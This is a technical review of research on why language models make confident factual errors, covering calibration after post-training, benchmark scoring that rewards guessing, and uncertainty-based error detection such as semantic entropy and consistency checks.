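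The choice of questions probably makes unassociated errors look easier to detect than they usually are. The researchers left out relations such as country of citizenship, which a model can often guess from a name. The relations they kept have many possible answers, so a model with no information about the person will usually have a flat distribution. A wrong guess about an Icelandic mayor's birthplace would also be unassociated, but the model's distribution would be peaked.

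Training a model to decline had the same difficulty. After training on 1,000 unassociated errors paired with refusals, along with 1,000 correct answers, Llama declined 82% of new questions that had led to unassociated errors, but only 28% of those that had led to associated errors. It also declined 29.5% of the questions it had answered correctly before training. When trained on associated errors instead, it still declined only 33% of new questions that had led to associated errors.

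### Famous wrong options

Associations can also matter when a model chooses from a list. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) argue that models prefer famous wrong answers to less famous right ones. They wrote several multiple-choice versions of each of 12,210 questions, changing only the three wrong options. Every wrong option has more Wikipedia page views than the correct answer in the "trap" version, and fewer in the "reverse" version.

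The researchers took the options that 22 open models chose in the trap version and grouped them by popularity. These results are for one of the four question sets, MuSiQue, whose questions take several steps to answer.

| Popularity of the chosen option | Average probability of the chosen option | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.53 | 46.4% |
| Medium | 0.57 | 56.5% |
| High | 0.52 | 3.5% |

Accuracy drops for highly popular choices mostly because the most popular option in the trap version of the test is always wrong by design. The more informative result is that the models were about as confident in highly popular choices as in the least popular ones, which were right nearly half the time.

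However, few of these errors came from sharp peaks. A probability of 0.52 on one of four options leaves much uncertainty. In the paper's main example, DeepSeek-V2-Lite picked Marguerite of Valois over the correct answer, Marie de' Medici, with a probability of only 0.276, barely above the 0.25 of a random guess. Abdallah and colleagues report for four models that 9% to 14% of predictions in the trap version put more than 95% of the probability on one option.

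The evidence that popularity causes errors is also mixed. Across all models and question sets, average accuracy was 43.8% in the trap version, 43.3% in the reverse version and 42.5% with randomly chosen wrong options. If fame drew models away from the right answer, accuracy should have been lowest in the trap version. The researchers suggest that some famous options are easy to rule out because they don't fit the question. They also note that about 29% of errors in the trap version were on questions the same model answered correctly in the reverse version. But average accuracy was nearly the same in both versions, so models must have made about as many errors in the reverse version on questions they answered correctly in the trap version.

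The effect was clearer in more capable models. On MuSiQue, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 67.3% in the reverse version to 58.7% in the trap version, and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 64.6% to 55.4%. The researchers had only these models' final answers, so the results don't show how confident the models were when they chose a famous wrong option.

### Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

A confident error might simply mean that the model has learned something false. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, tried to exclude this case by studying only questions that a model can answer correctly. Their procedure has three steps:

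1. Ask a question six times, once with greedy decoding and five times with sampling at temperature 0.5. Keep it only if all six answers exactly match the reference answer.
2. Ask it again after adding some text to the prompt, using greedy decoding, and keep the wrong answers.
3. Measure how certain the model was of each wrong answer.

The added text is either a request from a child who needs help with a big school project or a story about two students, Alice and Bob, who are taking a hard test that they only need to pass. Alice is smarter, but Bob answers the questions. The Alice and Bob version also includes a few spelling mistakes.

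Most answers stayed correct. With the child's request, Mistral 7B got 691 of about 19,600 trivia questions (3.5%) wrong. On Natural Questions, a set of Google searches, it got 10.7% wrong. The researchers had already removed many apparent errors that could have been correct answers worded differently.

They measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the first answer token, the gap between the two most probable tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold t that minimizes

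(number of errors with certainty above t) + (number of correct answers with certainty below t)

Suppose three errors have certainties of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, and three correct answers have 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. The best threshold lies between 0.3 and 0.4 and misclassifies only the error at 0.7, so one of the three errors counts as certain. The researchers set the threshold using equal numbers of errors and correct answers. Using the natural proportions, in which errors are rare, would have lowered the threshold and made more errors count as certain.

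In the first version of the paper, from February 2025, 10% to 40% of these errors were above the threshold, depending on the model, questions and measure. The pattern appeared in base and instruction-tuned models, and certainty was at least as high for Gemma 2 27B's errors as for Gemma 2 9B's.

An answer can count as "certain" here without being very probable. Mistral's threshold was about 0.5 in one test, and the paper's examples of certain errors from base models have probabilities of only 0.31, 0.42 and 0.49. The examples from instruction-tuned models have probabilities of 0.89 to 0.99, much closer to what most people would call a peak.

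Some of the answers counted as errors may also be correct. When asked for the measure of the number of different species in an area, Gemma answered "species richness", which is the standard term, but the reference answer is "biodiversity". Another model answered that Molly Parker played the mother in *Lost in Space*. She did in the 2018 series, but the reference answer is June Lockhart, who played the role in the original.

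### Are these errors just noise?

Among thousands of wrong answers, a few will have high probabilities by chance. Simhi and colleagues therefore checked whether a model is sure of a wrong answer on the same questions with both kinds of added text. They divided the number of questions where this happened with both kinds by the number where it happened with at least one. If it happened on 100 questions with each kind, and 40 questions were in both sets, the score would be 40 / 160, or 25%.

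With token probability as the measure of certainty, the overlap for base models was 21% to 35%, compared with 3% to 13% for random selections of the same number of errors. Errors made with high certainty therefore recur more often than chance would predict.

A second comparison weakens the claim that confident errors are a distinct kind of error. In base models, the least certain errors overlapped across prompts by 18% to 29%, nearly as much as the most certain ones. A model's certainty about a question, whether high or low, may simply be fairly stable when the prompt changes. The difference was larger in instruction-tuned models, where the most certain errors overlapped by 18% to 36% and the least certain by 10% to 19%.

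### A test with more ordinary prompts

The child's request and the story about Alice and Bob are unusual prompts. A follow-up paper, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), used 56 more realistic ones, including ordinary instructions to answer accurately and requests for help modelled on real conversations. In a small survey, people rated these prompts as neutral.

Models still gave wrong answers to questions they had answered correctly six times out of six. With a sample of ten realistic prompts, error rates on known questions were 4% to 5% for trivia and 7% to 11% for Natural Questions. Prompts that demanded accuracy had a similar effect. For example, Gemma 2 9B called a solid with five flat faces a "pentahedron", but changed its answer to "pentagon" after an instruction to give only correct and factual information.

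Across models, question sets and measures, 9% to 43% of the errors on known questions were above the certainty threshold. The share depended heavily on the measure. For Mistral 7B on Natural Questions, it was 40% by token probability but 20% by semantic entropy. Sampling several answers, as semantic entropy does, therefore flagged some errors that a single distribution missed.

When two models could both answer a question, they rarely both got it wrong under the same prompt. Their errors on these questions overlapped by only 9% to 16%. Comparing answers from several models might therefore catch some errors that a single model's probabilities don't reveal.

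### Objections to these experiments

The researchers set out to produce errors, so the results don't show how often such errors occur in normal use. Simhi and colleagues call this a main limitation of *HACK*. But the unusual wording doesn't seem essential, since Llama 3.1 8B got 6.2% of known trivia questions wrong with the Alice and Bob story and 5.2% with the realistic prompts. The number of worked examples may matter more. The prompts that tested knowledge included three and the altered prompts only one, so some of the errors may have come from the missing examples instead of the added text.

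A base model given the story about Alice and Bob may predict what Bob would say instead of stating the fact. If Bob is a mediocre student taking a hard test, a wrong answer is a plausible continuation.

Six correct answers also may not show that a model "knows" something. All six came from the same type of prompt, and Saynova and colleagues found that a model can give stable answers based on cues such as the sound of a name. In a later abstract, Simhi and colleagues use a more modest definition, in which the model "can consistently answer a question correctly" but fails after a seemingly trivial change to the prompt.

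*HACK* includes a partial test of this assumption. The researchers adjusted the model's internal representations in a direction that separates true answers from false ones. The adjustment adds no facts, so it should mainly help where the model has already stored the answer. On trivia questions, it corrected 13% to 21% of errors on known questions, compared with 5% to 7% of those on questions the model had got wrong all six times. The gap supports the distinction between the two groups, although most errors on known questions remained.

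Simhi and colleagues also report that detectors based on certainty do badly on these errors. That result is nearly circular, since they selected the errors for high certainty.

### How many errors can uncertainty still reveal?

The studies count different kinds of errors, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

| Study | Errors counted | Share that looks confident | Share that uncertainty could help reveal |
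|---|---|---|---|
| Cheang and colleagues | All errors on four facts about people | 14–16% (associated) | 84–86% |
| Simhi and colleagues, *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* | Errors on questions the model can answer | 10–40% | 60–90% |
| Simhi and colleagues, *HACK* | The same, with more ordinary prompts | 9–43% | 57–91% |

Abdallah and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues don't report a comparable share.

The last column is an upper limit on what a detector would catch in practice, because many correct answers are uncertain too. If Llama's scores follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 10% of its correct answers would catch about 60% of unassociated errors and 9% of associated ones, or about half of all the errors Cheang and colleagues counted.

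Confident errors on questions a model knows the answer to are probably a small share of all its errors. In *HACK*, Llama 3.1 8B answered 66% of trivia questions correctly all six times and 31% wrongly all six times. If it missed 5.2% of the first group under a realistic prompt and still missed all of the second, about 10% of its errors would be on questions it knew. Even if 43% of those were confident, the highest share in the study, they would be only about 4% of all errors. This estimate leaves out any confident errors among the other 90%, which could include learned falsehoods, associations like Obama's with Chicago, and guesses that strongly favor the most common answer.

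## Does the link survive training after pre-training?

The argument from flat distributions relies on how pre-training shapes a model's probabilities, but most people use assistants that have also been post-trained. Post-training often makes the probabilities less calibrated. It also seems to weaken the link between low probability and error, though much of the link remains in the open models that researchers have tested.

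### Calibration before and after

The best-known evidence comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which plots the model's confidence on multiple-choice questions against its accuracy. Before post-training, the two matched closely. After post-training, which included reinforcement learning from human feedback, they matched much less closely. GPT-4 is now old, but studies of open models have found similar results. Nakkiran and colleagues found that preference training damaged calibration, and *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) shows marked overconfidence in a version of Llama 3.1 8B after direct preference optimization.

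Rewarding correct answers encourages overconfidence even if every reward is accurate. Suppose the evidence favours one answer with a 60% chance of being right over another with 40%. Under the pre-training loss, the best probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. If the model instead earns 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, and p is the probability it gives the first answer, its expected score is

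0.6p + 0.4(1 − p)

This is 0.52 at p = 0.6 and 0.60 at p = 1, so training pushes p towards 1. Developers usually limit how far reinforcement learning can move a model from its starting point, which stops the distribution from collapsing completely.

The chat format also affects confidence. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when the user supplies the same answer.

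A more peaked distribution can still be informative. If a model gives its answers to two yes-or-no questions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, dividing the scores by a temperature of 0.5 raises these probabilities to 0.99 and 0.69. The model is now overconfident if it was calibrated before, but the second answer is still the more doubtful one. If post-training did nothing else, the AUROC on such questions would stay the same.

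### Errors when the right answer has some probability

Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, argue that instruction tuning makes models commit more sharply to an answer, whether right or wrong. They tested nine instruction-tuned and nine base models from the Qwen and Llama families, each on 3,000 short factual questions with greedy decoding.

A model can spell the same answer in several ways, which splits the answer's probability across several first tokens. For the answer "St Basil's Cathedral", one model gave 0.24 to "Saint", 0.12 to "St" and 0.13 to "C". These add up to 0.49, but greedy decoding picked "Mos", the start of a different answer, because it was the most likely single token at 0.31.

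To measure this, Yeom and colleagues took every accepted answer to a question, varied its capitalization and spacing, and collected the first token of each version. They added the probabilities of these tokens, usually 12 to 20. If the total was at least 0.2 and the final answer was still wrong, they called the error a commitment failure.

The table shows six of the nine instruction-tuned models. The last two columns cover only commitment failures in which the first token was wrong, as with "Mos".

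| Model | Accuracy | Commitment failures, share of errors | First token wrong, share of errors | Average probability of that wrong token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 8.3% | 16% | 2.9% | 0.31 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 29.4% | 32% | 6.0% | 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 36.4% | 41% | 6.0% | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 14.8% | 16% | 3.3% | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.8% | 33% | 8.8% | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 44.7% | 47% | 10.2% | 0.49 |

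Commitment failures made up 16% to 47% of errors, and the share rose with model size. Larger instruction-tuned models also assigned a higher probability to the wrong first token. In base models, that probability stayed near 0.30, going from 0.27 in the smallest Qwen model to 0.31 in the largest, and from 0.26 to 0.33 in Llama. Yeom and colleagues conclude that increasing model size makes errors more confident only when the models are also instruction-tuned.

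The comparison with base models supports that conclusion for the wrong token's probability but not for the share of commitment failures. That share was 42% for the 72B Qwen base model and 40% for the 70B Llama base model, close to the figures for their instruction-tuned versions. Larger models make fewer errors, but a larger share of those errors involve an answer to which the model gave some probability.

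The cutoff of 0.2 also hides a difference that appears at 0.4, where the share for the 70B Llama model was 37% after instruction tuning and 20% before it. At a cutoff of 0.1, the shares were nearly equal, at 54% after tuning and 56% before. This is consistent with instruction tuning making distributions more peaked, since a peaked distribution tends to give a token either a lot of probability or almost none.

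The size trend in Qwen mixes the effect of size with that of model generation, because the 72B model belongs to an older generation than the smaller ones. The increase from 0.31 to 0.44 within Qwen3.5 does not have this problem, since those models share a generation.

The distribution is also not sharply peaked when the wrong first token has an average probability of 0.57. In every error of this kind, the right answer's tokens hold at least 0.2 of the probability, so the wrong token has at most 0.8 and the entropy is at least 0.72 bits. A detector could still flag many of these errors, but it would also flag correct answers with similar entropy.

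Splitting the probability between spellings explains few of the errors. Yeom and colleagues grouped the tokens that belong to the same answer and picked the group with the highest total probability. In the two largest base models, this corrected 6% to 7% of the errors in which the first token was wrong. In their instruction-tuned versions, it corrected only about 2%, mainly because the right answer's probability was already concentrated on one spelling.

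### Shared first tokens

About 80% of the commitment failures began with an acceptable first token and went wrong later. For example, the model writes "Adam Levine" when the right answer is Adam Smith. If the model gives "Adam" a probability of 0.9 because it is about to write "Levine", the method still counts all of that probability as support for Adam Smith. Yeom and colleagues acknowledge that the measure can't distinguish this from real support for the right answer, so the 16% to 47% may greatly overstate how often a model had the right answer available.

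They tried to separate the cases using the second token. In the two largest instruction-tuned models, 77% and 83% of these errors also matched an accepted answer at the second token, and the entropy there was very low. They interpret this as early commitment to a whole phrase. But after "George", the token "Washington" is likely whether the model is about to name the president or the scientist George Washington Carver. Low entropy at the second token is therefore weak evidence of which person the model has settled on, as with "Darwin" after "Charles".

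The grading raises another doubt. Yeom and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if it failed a substring match with the accepted answers. If the test looks for an accepted answer inside the response, as such tests usually do, it would mark "George Washington Carver" correct when the accepted answer is "George Washington", so their example would not be among the errors. Some of the answers marked wrong may be correct but in a form the dataset doesn't list, which would also produce a high probability on the right first tokens.

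The stricter figure, the share of all errors with a wrong first token, ranges from 3% to 10%. Even this can include some overlap, because many names begin with the same token, such as "Saint".

The paper gives conflicting figures for answers in full sentences. For wrong answers, the main text reports an average probability of 0.77 on the right answer's tokens, but the appendix reports a figure near zero. Only the results for short answers can therefore be given much weight.

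### Can token probability still find errors?

The same experiments test more directly whether the link survives. The table shows how well the probability of the generated tokens separated wrong answers from right ones.

| Model | AUROC, base | AUROC, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.755 | 0.735 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.781 | 0.776 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.812 | 0.740 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.745 | 0.719 |
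| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.776 | 0.705 |

The instruction-tuned version did worse in all five pairs, by about 0.04 on average, but every score was still well above 0.5. The two versions got different questions wrong, so the comparison is not exact. The table leaves out four smaller Qwen pairs because those base models tended to begin with line breaks instead of an answer. Their low scores, between 0.30 and 0.52, may reflect this formatting more than a lack of information about errors.

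Models' internal representations also still contain information about errors after post-training. Yeom and colleagues trained simple classifiers on these representations, taken just before the models answered multiple-choice questions. In the middle layers of Qwen3.5 9B, the classifier predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.85 for the instruction-tuned version and 0.75 for the base version. In the last layer, the AUROC was about the same for both versions. Post-training may therefore change how a model expresses uncertainty without removing the information behind it.

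### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Whether an assistant answers or says "I don't know" depends on more than how uncertain it is. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), which grew out of their earlier paper, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that common tests encourage models to guess.

Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and no answer. A guess with probability q of being right then earns q points on average, which is always more than zero. With a penalty of L points for each error, the average becomes

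q − L(1 − q)

Guessing has a positive expected score only if q exceeds L / (1 + L). This threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential evaluations and found only one that gives any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit is small. Developers use scores on such evaluations to choose training data, methods and models, so the scoring can encourage a model to guess even if it never trains on the tests.

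Results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, show the effect on two OpenAI models. The second pair of rows gives the results after Kalai and colleagues told the models to always make a best guess.

| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
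| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini on the plain questions, but it also gives more than three times as many false answers. When both models have to guess, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate.

GPT-5-mini also mostly refused questions it would have gotten wrong. By default, 43% of its answers were right. Telling it to guess added answers to about 62% of the questions, and only about 9% of these extra answers were right. The model therefore had usable information about which answers were likely to be wrong, and the prompt determined whether it used that information.

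### Stating the scoring rule

Kalai and colleagues propose open rubrics, in which each question states how the test scores errors and refusals. They tried this on SimpleQA with four leading models of the time, comparing each model's answers with and without a simple check for hallucination. In the check, the model answers twice, judges whether the answers are consistent, and declines to answer if they are not. If the rubric doesn't penalize errors, there is no reason to decline, so the model picks the better of the two answers.

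The table shows the average score without the check, followed by the score with it.

| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | No penalty, rule stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

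The check lowered every model's score under ordinary accuracy scoring, so a developer who wanted a high score would leave it out. The check raised every score when the rule was stated.

Even without the check, stating the rule changed the models' behaviour. When the researchers applied a penalty of 1 without mentioning it, GPT-5 scored 0.05 and Grok 4 scored 0.02. When the prompt stated the penalty, they scored 0.18 and 0.22. But the models didn't adjust enough for larger penalties. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering.

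The experiment shows that open rubrics would favour one way of reducing hallucination, but not that developers would train more reliable models if leaderboards adopted those rubrics. Kalai and colleagues also note that users rarely state how serious an error would be, so a model that does well with explicit thresholds might still guess too often in ordinary conversations.

### Uncertainty and willingness to abstain

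Public rankings of "hallucination rates" often measure how willing a model is to abstain. AA-Omniscience, a test by the independent firm Artificial Analysis, takes the questions a model did not answer correctly and reports the share on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining:

rate = wrong / (wrong + declined)

This rate doesn't measure whether a model's distributions were flat or peaked when it gave wrong answers. It can change a lot without any change to the model's weights. On SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini's rate by this formula was 25% on the plain questions and 98% when the prompt told it to guess, an instruction that added no facts.

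A model can also have a low rate with poor detection. A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%, even if its token probabilities were useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Training for calibration

Several groups have tried to restore calibration after post-training. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* adds a penalty for calibration error to the fine-tuning loss. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) uses the pre-trained model as a reference for correcting the post-trained one.

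Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, change the reward used in reinforcement learning. An ordinary correctness reward gives every wrong answer zero, so it doesn't matter whether a model's wrong answers are all the same or all different. Their method samples several answers to each question and gives each one the reward

Q + λ [Q × a + (1 − Q)(1 − a)]

Q is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and a is the share of the other samples that agree with the answer in meaning. The weight λ rises from 0.8 to 1.2 during training. The reward is higher for a right answer when more of the other samples agree with it, and for a wrong answer when fewer do.

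In this example, three of eight samples give the right year, four give the same wrong year and one gives a different wrong year. With λ = 1, the rewards are as follows.

| Answer | Samples | Agreement a | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right year | 3 | 2/7 | 1.29 |
| Repeated wrong year | 4 | 3/7 | 0.57 |
| Other wrong year | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |

The training algorithm compares each reward with the group's average, which is 0.89 here. It makes the right year more probable and the repeated wrong year less probable. The isolated wrong year also scores above average, which helps keep wrong answers varied.

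The correctness term is essential. When Yu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on the agreement term alone, its accuracy on HotpotQA, a set of multi-step questions, fell from 19% to about 3%. A model that is nearly always wrong can get a high agreement reward by giving a different wrong answer each time.

They trained three instruction-tuned models on 10,000 HotpotQA questions, then tested them on new questions from that set and on three other question sets. For each test question, they sampled 16 answers, computed the semantic entropy and converted it into a confidence score, exp(−entropy). They measured calibration with expected calibration error, which groups questions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. An error of 0.11 means confidence and accuracy differ by 11 percentage points on average.

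| Model | Measure | Before training | Correctness reward only | With agreement reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Calibration error | 0.173 | 0.186 | 0.108 |
| | AUROC | 0.747 | 0.767 | 0.834 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Calibration error | 0.259 | 0.258 | 0.111 |
| | AUROC | 0.788 | 0.782 | 0.868 |
| Mistral 7B | Calibration error | 0.201 | 0.206 | 0.130 |
| | AUROC | 0.743 | 0.748 | 0.805 |

The agreement reward improved both measures for all three models. Training on correctness alone changed calibration very little here, although such training is often said to damage it. This may be because the models had already gone through post-training.

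The improvement also appears with uncertainty measures other than semantic entropy. Yu and colleagues applied four others to the same answers, and the agreement reward gave the best result in 23 of 24 comparisons. On average, accuracy was at most 2 percentage points lower than with the correctness reward, but Llama's accuracy on HotpotQA was 27% instead of 31%.

Two competing methods, which train the model to state its confidence in words or numbers, had higher calibration error on average and lower AUROC for all three models. However, Yu and colleagues scored those methods on a single greedy answer, so part of the other method's advantage may come from having 16 samples to compare.

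The results cover only short answers, but they suggest that the link between varied answers and error can come from post-training as well as pre-training, since this reward directly trains a model to give varied answers when it is wrong.

### Hidden reasoning and missing probabilities

Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and companies often hide it from users. This changes what the probabilities of the final answer measure. If z stands for the reasoning and a for the answer, the model's overall probability for a is

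P(a) = Σ_z P(z) P(a | z)

Suppose a model is asked when a bridge opened, and its reasoning reaches 1931 in 60% of runs and 1932 in the other 40%. The model then repeats that year as its answer with a probability of 0.99. The entropy at the answer is only 0.08 bits in every run, but the answers across many runs have an entropy of 0.97 bits. A user who sees only the token probabilities at the answer would find the same sharp peak whichever year the model gave.

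The uncertainty has moved into the reasoning, where it is harder to interpret. Yeom and colleagues cite a finding that about 20% of the tokens in written reasoning have high entropy and steer it. A flat distribution at one of these tokens might reflect a choice between two methods that lead to the same answer.

Restricted access to a closed model's probabilities can also make it impossible to calculate entropy exactly. Suppose an online service returns only the top five tokens, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.06 and 0.04. The remaining 0.1 could belong to three other tokens or be spread over the rest of a 201,088-token vocabulary, so the entropy could be anywhere from 2.2 to 3.8 bits. If the service returns only the chosen token's probability, we can calculate −log p but not entropy.

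For this reason, Yeom and colleagues could not check whether closed models show the same sharpening. They tested only open models with up to 72 billion parameters, and the most capable assistants could behave differently.

Comparing repeated answers avoids both problems, because it needs no token probabilities and each new answer comes from a fresh run of the reasoning. The consistency check by Kalai and colleagues is a small test of this on closed reasoning models. The difference between a model's scores with and without a one-point penalty for errors is its share of wrong answers. The table uses the questions that did not state the scoring rule.

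| Model | Right, without check | Wrong, without check | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

For the first three models, the check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers and 14% to 27% of the right ones. For Claude Opus 4.5, it removed a third of the wrong answers and 8% of the right ones. So disagreement between just two answers was still a useful sign of error after extensive post-training. But many wrong answers passed the check. They made up 13% of the remaining answers for Gemini 3 Pro and 37% for Claude Opus 4.5.
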